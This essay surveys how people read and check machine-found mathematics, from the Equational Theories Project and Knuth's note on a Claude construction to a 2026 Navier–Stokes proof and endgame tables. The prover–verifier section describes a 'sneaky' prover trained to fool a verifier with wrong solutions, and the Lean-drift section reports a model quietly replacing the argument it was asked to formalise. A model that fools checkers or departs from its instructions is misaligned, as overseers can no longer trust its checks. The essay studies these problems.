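Nobody could rework every proof in the Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao started in September 2024. Its volunteers studied a set with a single operation, ◇, and assumed nothing about that operation. They took the 4,694 simplest equations that it might satisfy, each using ◇ at most four times, and asked, for every ordered pair of different equations, whether the first implies the second. This gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

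The volunteers settled all the implications between the equations and had Lean check the answers. About 37 per cent of the implications hold. The volunteers needed separate proofs for only about 10,000 of these, because if one equation implies a second and the second implies a third, the first also implies the third. Automated provers such as Vampire found many of the proofs, and volunteers wrote programs to translate them into Lean. People could then rely on the results without reading the proofs, and they spent much of their time on the few implications that the standard methods couldn't settle. They had to invent new ways of constructing operations to refute some of these.

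They also rewrote a few of the machine proofs for human readers. One concerns the equation

x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z),

which can hold for all x, y and z only if the set has just one element. It is hard to see why from the equation. Bruno Le Floch, one of the volunteers, wrote a proof that fits on one page. In 2025 Tao recorded himself formalising this page in Lean, which took him about half an hour. He worked line by line with the help of AI tools and didn't need an overview of the argument. So even a proof that is short and written for people can be checked by someone who has not worked out its main idea.

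### Knuth's proof of Claude's construction

In early 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a note, *Claude's Cycles*, about a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem concerns all points with three coordinates i, j and k, each a whole number from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way steps lead from each point, each adding 1 to a different coordinate, with m − 1 wrapping around to 0. Knuth wanted to divide all the steps into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once.

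His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude, which found a construction after 31 attempts in about an hour. It worked for every odd m that Stappers tested, but it came without a proof, which Knuth supplied. To follow the first of the three trips, let s be the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. The rule for the next step is:

| Value of s | Coordinate to increase |
|---|---|
| 0 | i if j = m − 1, otherwise k |
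| m − 1 | k if i = 0, otherwise j |
| anything else | k if i = m − 1, otherwise j |

We could check this for m = 3 by following all 27 steps, but that wouldn't explain why it works for other odd numbers. To explain that, we start with the rule that i increases only when s = 0 and j = m − 1. For each value of i, these two conditions determine k, so the trip can leave each layer of points with the same i at only one point. We still have to show that it visits all m² points of a layer before leaving.

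Knuth also found that Claude's construction is one of exactly 760 constructions of the same general form that work for every odd m greater than 1. Claude needed only one, but its solution led Knuth to study the whole family.

### Could readers tell which proofs a program wrote?

Ganesalingam and Gowers's human-style prover doesn't need to rework a proof afterwards, because the moves it uses to find the proof also supply the sentences of the written proof. For example, when it deduces a new fact, it fills in a template such as "since [facts], [new fact]". A second stage joins sentences and removes repetition. If the previous sentence stated that x is in A, this stage changes "since A is open and x is in A" to "therefore, since A is open".

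To test their program's proofs, Ganesalingam and Gowers chose five elementary problems and asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to prove them too, without telling them why. In 2013 Gowers posted all 15 proofs on his blog in random order and asked readers to comment on them and rate their clarity and style. He didn't mention that a program had written five of them. None of the readers suspected it, though they preferred the human proofs for most of the problems.

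One of the readers' complaints was about the program's explanations of how it chose a value. To prove that the overlap of two open sets is open, one needs a distance δ small enough for both. If η is small enough for the first set and θ for the second, the smaller of the two works for both. The program first worked out that δ must not exceed η or θ, then chose it. Mathematicians often announce the value at the start and show later that it works. Readers preferred this style, even though it hides how the writer found the value.

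In a second post, Gowers revealed that one proof of each problem came from a program, and asked readers to vote on which it was. Each problem got at least 300 votes, and one got more than 1,000. Typically about half the voters guessed correctly, compared with the third expected from random guessing among three proofs. Slightly under half of those who did said they were certain. Many readers noticed that the program ended every proof with "we are done", which gave them a clue. Ganesalingam and Gowers concluded only that the proofs were not obviously a program's work. They couldn't tell how many voters were mathematicians, and they didn't test whether readers understood the program's proofs any better than other machine proofs.

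### Euclid's propositions, proved again

Language models also write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, but mathematicians have complained that these proofs are hard to interpret, including after the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a measurable difference between such proofs and human ones. They had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared the results with Thomas Heath's classic English translation. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model was given the statement, Euclid's definitions, postulates and common notions, and the statements of earlier propositions. It had to write a proof and list everything it had used.

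The researchers compared two lists by dividing the number of items that appear on both by the number that appear on at least one. If one proof cites items 1, 2 and 3 and another cites 2, 3 and 4, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The average similarity was about 0.68 between different runs of Opus, but only about 0.37 between Opus and Heath.

About 40 per cent of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. The earlier propositions Opus cited also tended to come from further back in the book. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". For example, the proof of Proposition 5.18 in Heath's text is by contradiction and uses three earlier propositions about proportions. Opus proved it directly from the definition of proportion, so the two proofs had no citations in common.

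| Source | Average words per proof | Proofs by a different route from Heath's |
|---|---|---|
| Heath's Euclid | 314 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 35% |

Most of the other proofs followed Heath's route but cited more or fewer steps. Opus took a different route more often when Heath's proof was long, from 10 per cent of the time for the shortest proofs to 69 per cent for the longest. An AI judge sorted the proofs into these categories. Two of the researchers then checked all the errors the judge had found in Opus's proofs and 18 of the proofs it had classed as taking a different route. They confirmed 26 errors in 1,395 proofs, and Opus corrected all of them when it tried again.

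Opus often seemed to prove again what Euclid had already proved. Where its route differed from Heath's, on average 47 per cent of the items that only Opus cited were results that Heath's citations ultimately depend on. Explicitly telling Astra to prefer later, established propositions had almost no effect.

Some of the difference may come from the set-up, because the models had to list everything they used, whereas Euclid left many common notions unstated. That requirement can't explain why the models also cited more distant propositions. The figure of 0.68 comes from comparing a model with itself, although Li and colleagues report that different models also resembled one another more than they resembled Heath. There was only one human text, and two modern mathematicians might also differ a lot from Euclid and from each other.

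Euclid's proofs were probably in the models' training data. If the models had memorized them, their own proofs should have been more like Heath's, so memorization doesn't explain the gap. A more serious limitation is that nobody measured how well people understood the proofs. Li and colleagues expect a proof that keeps returning to distant results to be harder to read, because the reader has to keep track of more connections. That is plausible, but some readers may prefer a proof from the definitions to one that requires them to remember three theorems.

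### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can change how they train a model instead of changing its instructions. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. Readers with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as they had judging solutions from before this training.

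The researchers then used a prover–verifier game, an idea that others had proposed in 2021. It involves a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two parts:

1. The verifier learns to judge whether a solution is correct, from examples with known answers.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns one for incorrect solutions that do so.

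The sneaky solutions contain errors that the verifier still misses, and in the next round it learns to reject these solutions. The helpful prover must then write solutions that a more careful verifier will accept. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although no person had taken part in the game. But people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the training also made mistakes more convincing.

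Solutions that were easier to check were correct less often than those of a model trained only for correctness. The researchers called this loss the legibility tax. A 2026 successor, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tries to avoid it by training one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions so that a verifier can check them, without changing the answers. The second model does roughly what Fitelson and Dahn did for EQP.

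People in these experiments judged whether a solution was right, which is easier to measure than whether they understood why. The method also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier. A reader of a new research proof has no known answer to check against, and a convincing explanation could still contain a mistake.

### Reading too much into AM

People who interpret a program's output can also credit the program with ideas it doesn't contain. Lenat's 1976 thesis described AM, the predecessor of his Eurisko, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts. AM started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 heuristics for modifying them and judging the results. Lenat reported that it rediscovered numbers, multiplication, primes and Goldbach's conjecture.

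AM developed numbers from a short program that tested whether two lists are equal by comparing their first elements and then the rest. AM removed one of these comparisons, which left a test of whether two lists have the same length. It then replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so that all lists of the same length became identical. The list (T T T) can serve as the number 3. But Lenat, not AM, named these lists "numbers", and a reader who sees that name may assume that AM's concept included everything people associate with numbers.

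In 1984 the computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's general description of AM with his detailed account of its heuristics. The general description suggested a simple, uniform program that made discoveries using broad heuristics. Ritchie and Hanna found that the heuristics often contained special-purpose procedures that this description did not cover, and that the step to numbers seemed to depend on a very specialised one. Other researchers couldn't tell from the published account how much AM had discovered and how much Lenat had built in. Lenat had also reworded some of AM's printed output in his thesis. He admitted that the original was harder to follow, but denied that his version added anything.

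Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own explanation the same year. AM wrote its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language designed for working with lists. A small random change to such a program often gives another meaningful operation on lists, as it did with the test for equality. They thought that AM had succeeded largely because Lisp suited the mathematics it was exploring, and that it ran out of discoveries when the programs for its concepts became too long for small changes to be useful.

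An interpretation of the Robbins proof is easier to test than an interpretation of AM's lists. A reader who takes A to mean "false" can check that reading against the equation A + 2x = 2x, which the proof establishes. AM didn't prove anything, so to find out whether its lists worked as numbers, a reader would need to know what the program later did with them and which heuristics it used.

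## The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 and the attempts to read it

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a dense, 166-page machine proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, along with a formal version that Lean had accepted. Lean's acceptance gave readers good reason to believe the theorem, but they had little idea why it was true. People were still writing clearer versions of EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture years after it appeared, and that proof had only fifteen lines.

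### What OpenAI announced

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Let u be the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force. Then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a bit of fluid as it moves. On the right, viscosity evens out differences in speed, pressure pushes fluid from high pressure to low, and f is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

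The official prize problem has four versions, and proving any one of them would settle it. Under statements A and B, a flow without an outside force always stays smooth, in unbounded space and in periodic space. Under statements C and D, a flow with a smooth force can break down in those same two settings. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. According to its main theorem, for every viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region, that can set a fluid at rest in motion and drive its speed to infinity at time 1 while its total kinetic energy stays finite.

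The theorem leaves A and B open, because a fluid that breaks down under a carefully chosen force might never break down without one. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that most people mean the unforced versions when they speak of the Navier–Stokes problem. On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute nevertheless said that the problem "has apparently been settled", and that it would evaluate the work at its usual unhurried pace. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

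### How the agents found it

OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It ran an unreleased model as many agents, which could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups of agents worked on A and B and others on C and D, so OpenAI did not have to guess the answer beforehand.

The researchers also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours by finding a singularity that forms without an outside force. OpenAI writes that this surprised its researchers. They then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the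 best ideas from each group and pass them on.

The group that succeeded had received this guidance. Its agents, about 10,000 working at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages. They reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

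According to OpenAI, no person contributed a mathematical idea. But people decided which problem deserved more effort and arranged for the groups to share their progress, much as McCune adjusted EQP between runs.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working towards the same result with Levent Alpöge, has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from work the two did using its models. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denies having seen or used their work. However, OpenAI can't rule out that anonymised usage data helped to improve its models.

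### What experts had expected

Mathematicians had expected a solution soon. Martin Hairer of EPFL says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a singularity in the Euler equations for a fluid whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions inside a cylinder. However, the cylinder has walls, which the prize problem doesn't allow.

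Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers and studied fluids with no walls. They layered infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combined flow broke down, and by 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations with an added force. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the sum of these forces was rough. The remaining task was to find a similar construction in which the total force was smooth.

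In the summer of 2026, an expert who knew this work could reasonably have bet that someone would soon prove statement C, without knowing what the singular flow would look like or whether a person or a machine would find it. This resembles Vingean uncertainty, except that the expectation came from the state of the field rather than from a system's record.

### A vortex that feeds itself

Any smooth incompressible flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations for some force. We can choose the velocity u and pressure p, put them into the equations and call whatever is left over f. If the flow's speed becomes infinite, f usually does too, which shows only that an infinitely strong force can make the fluid break down. The hard part is choosing a flow whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

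OpenAI's flow is a vortex around a vertical axis. Fluid spirals in towards the axis, spins faster as it gets closer, and escapes along the axis. The centre of the vortex changes as follows, where τ is the time left before the singularity and h is a fixed positive number below 1/100.

| Property of the centre | Proportional to | Change when τ falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) | falls to a tenth |
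| Height | τ^(1/2 − h) | falls to about a tenth |
| Speed around and along the axis | τ^(−1/2 − h) | rises about tenfold |
| Kinetic energy | τ^(1/2 − 3h) | falls to about a tenth |

The last row follows from the others because kinetic energy is proportional to volume times the square of the speed. The speed grows without bound, but the volume of fluid moving that fast shrinks so quickly that its kinetic energy tends to zero.

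The vortex has three zones. In the core, the largest terms of the equations cancel on their own. Far from the axis, the fluid only circles and gradually slows through friction, which is an exact solution of the equations. These two flows don't fit together, so the ring-shaped zone between them, the annulus, has a large leftover term. The construction cancels it with rapid oscillations, called pulses. The equations multiply the velocity by itself, and although an oscillation averages to zero, its square doesn't, so the pulses can have a steady effect on the surrounding flow.

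A long series of smaller corrections deals with the terms that this leading picture leaves out. The force f is whatever remains after all these steps.

### Why the force can't simply be dropped

Two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who had taken part in the AlphaEvolve experiments, said that the paper "is not written for humans" and needed serious rewriting. Some mathematicians could still learn from it without following all of it.

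Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, collected statements from the manuscript and deduced what the flow must be like if those statements are true. They make no claim to have verified the construction. They picked out two properties:

- The flow, averaged around the axis, grows no faster than certain powers of 1/τ, much as in the table above.
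- Inside the core, the flow looks exactly the same from every direction around the axis.

They then asked what would happen if a flow had both properties and its force were analytic, not just smooth. A function is analytic if a power series describes it near every point, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. A smooth function can be more flexible. For example, the function that equals zero for x ≤ 0 and e^(−1/x) for x > 0 is smooth, even though it is zero on one side and positive on the other. OpenAI's force needs this flexibility because it is zero outside a bounded region.

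Their proof that an analytic force rules out the singularity has three main steps:

1. If the force is analytic in space, so is the velocity at each moment before the singular time.
2. The flow is exactly symmetric in the core. An analytic flow that is symmetric in a small region is symmetric throughout, so the pulses can't break the symmetry anywhere.
3. The bounds on the averaged flow now apply to the flow itself. By magnifying the flow around the supposed singular point, Constantin and colleagues show that its speed there stays finite.

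A force of zero is analytic, so we can't solve the unforced problem by switching off the force near the singular point of OpenAI's vortex while keeping the two properties. Constantin and colleagues also show that the asymmetric part of the flow and its first three derivatives can't all stay bounded, so the breakdown can't happen without the violent ripples outside the core.

These conclusions explain much about what the force and the ripples are for, though the mathematicians never checked how OpenAI's manuscript produces them. If the manuscript contained a mistake, their theorem would still be true, but it might describe a vortex that nobody has constructed.

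On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a singularity with no outside force. If they are right, their flow must lack at least one of the two properties. Hindustan Times reported within days that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the paper's formal statement matches the problem, and that the team had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

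### Rewriting the core and the annulus

In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) try to make the written proof readable. Their first part covers the vortex before the pulses are added and is more than 170 pages long, longer than OpenAI's entire manuscript. They claim no original mathematical contribution.

Much of the added length explains how the pieces determine one another and why the choices are made in this order. Lei and Ren first prescribe the flow away from the axis, with a temporary flow in the middle. This fixes the pressure along the axis. They then replace the temporary flow with a core that is smooth at the axis and has exactly that pressure. Finally, they adjust the join so that five totals, including one for rotation and one for pressure, have the values the outer flow requires.

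Lei and Ren also introduce a linear model of the core, which makes some of OpenAI's choices easier to understand. The pulses work only if a number κ stays above 2 throughout the annulus. This number compares how sharply the flow changes with distance from the axis to how fast it rotates. It is hard to estimate in the full equations because the unknown quantities multiply one another. The linear model has no such products, and in it Lei and Ren find that κ is above 3 at the edge of the core. They then prove that the true core is close enough to the model to keep κ at 5/2 or more, so the model explains why κ exceeds 2 with room to spare.

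Lei and Ren leave the pulses to a companion paper. In the first part, they explain the leftover that the pulses have to cancel and why it has a form that pulses can cancel, but not how the cancellation works.

### A vortex on a laptop

Ramani Duraiswami, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, read the construction on 12 September and recognised the geometry. In 1998 he and Nail Gumerov had solved the equations for a fluid swirling between two porous cylinders. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (Duraiswami, 2026) describes a four-day attempt to compute OpenAI's vortex. Claude wrote the code and drafted the text under his direction.

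Duraiswami obtained numbers for the leading flow and could draw it, including the inward spiral and the current along the axis. His calculation also explained why fluid has to pass through the vortex's middle plane in OpenAI's construction, a choice that looks arbitrary in the manuscript. He found that a core that is symmetric above and below that plane, with fluid leaving equally at both ends, can't meet the conditions for joining it to the outer flow, though it might seem the simplest design. A core with flow through the plane met the conditions to within 0.2 per cent.

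His pictures help people see the mechanism, but they do not test the theorem. His vortex is still not the one in the proof, and every smooth flow he computed failed the further condition that lets pulses cancel the leftover in the annulus. He did not attempt the pulses, the smaller corrections or the full flow with its force, and he concluded that the annulus lies at distances from the axis that no computation can reach.

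The stretched vortex thins more slowly than OpenAI's comparison to spaghetti suggests, because its ratio of height to radius grows only like τ^(−h). Duraiswami calculates that this factor is just 1.4 when τ has fallen to 10⁻¹⁵. Long before then, vapour bubbles would form in a real liquid and a real gas would start to compress, so the equations would no longer describe either.

### One lemma, two proofs

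These readers all worked from the written manuscript. Lean had not checked its steps, though the readers might have assumed it had, since OpenAI had released the manuscript and the Lean code together. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed on 6 October that passages of the manuscript and the corresponding Lean code contained different claims with different proofs.

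Their clearest example is Lemma 8.6, about a smooth function F on the plane. F repeats in both directions and has an average of zero. If G is the function whose rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) is F, the lemma bounds G and its derivatives in terms of the derivatives of F.

We can write F as a sum of waves. Each wave has a pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), which count how often it repeats in each direction. To get from F to G, we divide each wave by a fixed constant times

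d = (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂.

Since √2 is irrational, d is zero only for k = (0, 0), and F has no such wave because its average is zero. But d can be small, as for k = (12, −5), where it is about −0.03 and dividing by it magnifies the wave about 34 times, apart from the constant. In general, the magnification grows at most in proportion to |k|, the length of the pair.

Waves with large |k| are weak if F is smooth. If F has n bounded derivatives, the wave for k has a size of at most some constant times |k|^(−n). Taking m derivatives of G multiplies this by up to |k|^m, and the division by d contributes another factor of up to |k|. To bound the mth derivatives of G, we therefore add up terms no larger than a constant times

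|k|^m × |k| × |k|^(−n) = |k|^(m + 1 − n).

The manuscript uses four extra derivatives of F (n = m + 4), which makes the terms |k|^(−3). The number of pairs with length about r is proportional to r, so the sum behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. With only three extra derivatives, the sum would behave like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, and this argument would fail.

The Lean code uses n = m + 5. Its terms shrink like |k|^(−4), so its sum is also finite, but it requires one more derivative of F than the manuscript's lemma to reach the same conclusion. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker than the lemma and doesn't prove it. The same five-derivative requirement appears elsewhere in the code.

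This difference is harmless. The manuscript's argument is short enough to check by hand, and the weaker bound must be enough for the rest of the Lean proof, because the kernel accepted the proof. The manuscript and the Lean proof differ more deeply in how they show that two solutions must be identical. The manuscript bounds an effect of the pressure with a textbook theorem about certain operators. The Lean proof divides the expression differently, uses only an easier case of that theorem, and reaches a bound that contains an extra quantity. The two bounds are hard to compare, and checking one argument does not check the other.

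### Why a translation can drift

Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to the success criterion. An AI system given a written proof and a formal statement revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Lean does not check whether the code follows the written argument, so the system may repair a faulty step or replace a sound one that is awkward to formalise.

They demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It instead returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, which showed that the claim was true even though the user's proof was wrong.

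When Bastounis and colleagues asked the same model about the two passages, it described each discrepancy in just over three minutes. They then had to check the manuscript and the code by hand, which took far longer. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, though people can still compare one lemma with one piece of code.

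The study led by Anders Hansen concludes that the Lean code establishes the theorem but gives no assurance that the written proof is correct, so the manuscript needs the same peer review as any other. The study expressly does not claim that the manuscript contains an error. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

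That reply is plausible and doesn't undermine the theorem. But it also means that Lean's check of the proof doesn't establish the particular steps people are trying to understand. Lei and Ren wrote out their own calculations for the part they covered, so readers can check those directly. Constantin and colleagues relied on the manuscript's printed statements, which would be best supported by a human check or a Lean theorem that states exactly the same thing.

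### 722 manuscripts in one day

On the day the mismatch study appeared, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, on 372 open problems in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science. An internal model had produced most of the work. This time OpenAI had consulted a new advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release the manuscripts.

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, assessed the release that week in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026). OpenAI said that it had formalised about 300 of the main results, leaving many without a machine check. It had already withdrawn three papers because of an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes invalidated their results. One of Lee's senior colleagues, who found a favourite problem among those supposedly solved, told her that the paper would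 have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

Readers who gave up on the Navier–Stokes manuscript could still rely on the Lean proof. When a manuscript has no formal proof, the only reason for such readers to believe its result is the model's general record, which the early corrections show is imperfect. A few dozen experts also cannot read 722 papers as closely as Lei and Ren read part of one.

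### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI released almost nothing to read with its next claim about a Millennium problem. Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem is to show that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists. According to the announcement, which Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI's models wrote the proof on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October.

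OpenAI gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private while they assessed it. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians called for its immediate release. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean, but not the manuscript. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members had checked that the formal statement matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

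Withholding the manuscript mattered less once the code was public. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to turn the Lean proof back into prose, as Woit notes in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The prose may be easier to read, but someone still has to check that it matches the code, for the same reason Bastounis and colleagues gave for checking translations into Lean. By late November the committee had given in to criticism and released the original 1,147 pages too, according to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

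Experts still disagree about what the proof establishes. A proof of "weak existence" shows that a sequence of approximations has some limit, but it may not establish the properties of the resulting theory. The official problem description does not accept such a proof as a solution unless further arguments establish those properties. Woit argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence and that its claim to have solved part of the prize problem is therefore untrue. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, calls the proof a "very important milestone" and notes that it builds on a programme Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. He thinks a proof of the mass gap is still "pretty far off".

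Lean can't settle this disagreement, because Woit disputes which theorem OpenAI proved, not whether the proof is valid. The committee's assessments of OpenAI's further claims, about the theory of quarks and a proposed unified theory, were still highly incomplete when the manuscript came out.

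## Learning from what a search program found

The people who rewrote the Navier–Stokes proof wanted to understand one theorem. People who study a chess program usually hope to learn something more general that they can use in positions the program hasn't analysed for them. Their success is easier to check because they can try what they have learned on new positions.

### Building an endgame table backwards

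An endgame table lists every position that can arise with a given handful of chess pieces. For each one it gives the result under perfect play and the number of moves needed to reach it. A program builds the table backwards from checkmate:

1. List every arrangement of the pieces twice, once with each side to move.
2. Mark a position as lost if the side to move is in checkmate.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
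4. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a round adds no new marks. All the remaining positions are draws.

Suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook, and Black has only a king. If the rook is on c8 and Black's king is on a8, Black is in checkmate, so step 2 marks the position as lost. If the rook is on c1 instead and it is White's move, step 3 marks the position as won, because White can play the rook to c8. Now put Black's king on b8, with the rook still on c1 and Black to move. White's pieces cover every square next to the king except a8, so Black has to move there, which leads to the position that step 3 marked as won for White. Step 4 therefore marks the position with the king on b8 as lost.

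The program goes through every position, so it doesn't need to estimate which side is better, but the table it builds is large. Five pieces can stand on 64 squares in about a billion ways, including the impossible and mirror-image positions that the program leaves out, and each further piece multiplies the number by about 60. A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so programs build the smaller tables first and look up the results of captures in them.

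### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for a king and knight against a king and two bishops. The defender puts the knight diagonally next to a corner, with the king beside it. For more than a century, players believed that this position was a draw.

Ken Thompson, a programmer at Bell Labs, computed the table for this ending in 1983. It showed that the bishops win from almost every position, including the one that Kling and Horwitz had thought safe. In the longest of these wins, White needs 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate. Tournament players can't always use the result, because a player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

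Larger tables contain much longer wins. Researchers in Moscow completed the tables for seven pieces in 2012 and found a checkmate that takes 549 moves. Partial searches of eight-piece endings have since found even longer wins. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a win of more than 200 moves from an earlier table. He thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned the game the day before.

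### What strong players took from the tables

Ken Thompson had already tested a grandmaster, Walter Browne, against a table in the late 1970s. Textbooks said that a queen beats a rook, and Browne bet that he could win this ending against a program that defended using the table. He started from a position that the queen can win in 31 moves, but failed to win within fifty. He studied the ending for about two weeks, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. He had learned enough to win, but still took many more moves than the table showed were necessary.

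Others tried to write down what they learned. The grandmaster John Nunn searched the tables for instructive positions and published several books of examples and guidelines in the 1990s, starting with rook endings. John Roycroft, an expert on composed endgame problems, studied the table for two bishops against a knight. He could describe the stages of a typical win but found no set of rules that would let a player win reliably.

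Extracting rules with programs was also difficult. Some early learning programs turned endgame data into decision trees, which are branching series of questions about the board. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues recall in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) that chess experts struggled to understand these trees because they were so complex, even though people had chosen the features used in the questions. A later program learned the best play for positions at most one move deep. Its designers limited each definition to about seven clauses because psychologists had suggested that short-term memory holds about seven items.

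### Michie's three criteria

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence who worked on chess endings, proposed in 1988 that we judge learning programs partly by what people learn from them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises his three levels:

- A weak learner gets better at making predictions as it sees more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules.
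- An ultra-strong learner also communicates this to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

The last criterion needs a comparison, because people can learn from examples without any help. Ai and colleagues define the effect of an explanation as

average score with the explanation − average score without it,

where both groups see the same examples and then answer new questions. A positive result means that the explanation helped, and a negative one that it did harm. Browne's improvement doesn't pass this test, because nobody knows how much he would have gained from two weeks of ordinary practice.

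Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported the first success in 2018. A program had learned the definition of a relation from examples and expressed it as logical rules. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, people couldn't reliably work out the relation from the examples but could apply the program's definition to new cases.

### Explanations that helped and explanations that did harm

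Ai and colleagues, who included Muggleton, then looked for explanations that make people perform worse. They first tested university students, schoolchildren and paid online participants on noughts and crosses, but found no consistent effect. The adults already played well, and the information seemed to overwhelm the schoolchildren.

The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which nine territories lie on three islands and carry symbols for resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Every line in noughts and crosses corresponds to one of these combinations, so the strategy is the same, but few people notice.

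A learning program called MIPlain had produced rules for the player who moves first. They use the idea of a pair, which is two of the three territories in a winning combination when the third is still free. In words, the rules are:

- To win in one move, complete a combination.
- To win in two, move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and choose it so that you can then use the rule for winning in two.

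Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions, and answered 15 more. Everyone found out which moves in the training positions were right, but only one group also got explanations based on MIPlain's rules. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 online participants with average starting scores.

| Type of position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | no clear difference |
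| Win in two moves | higher scores |
| Win in three moves | lower scores |

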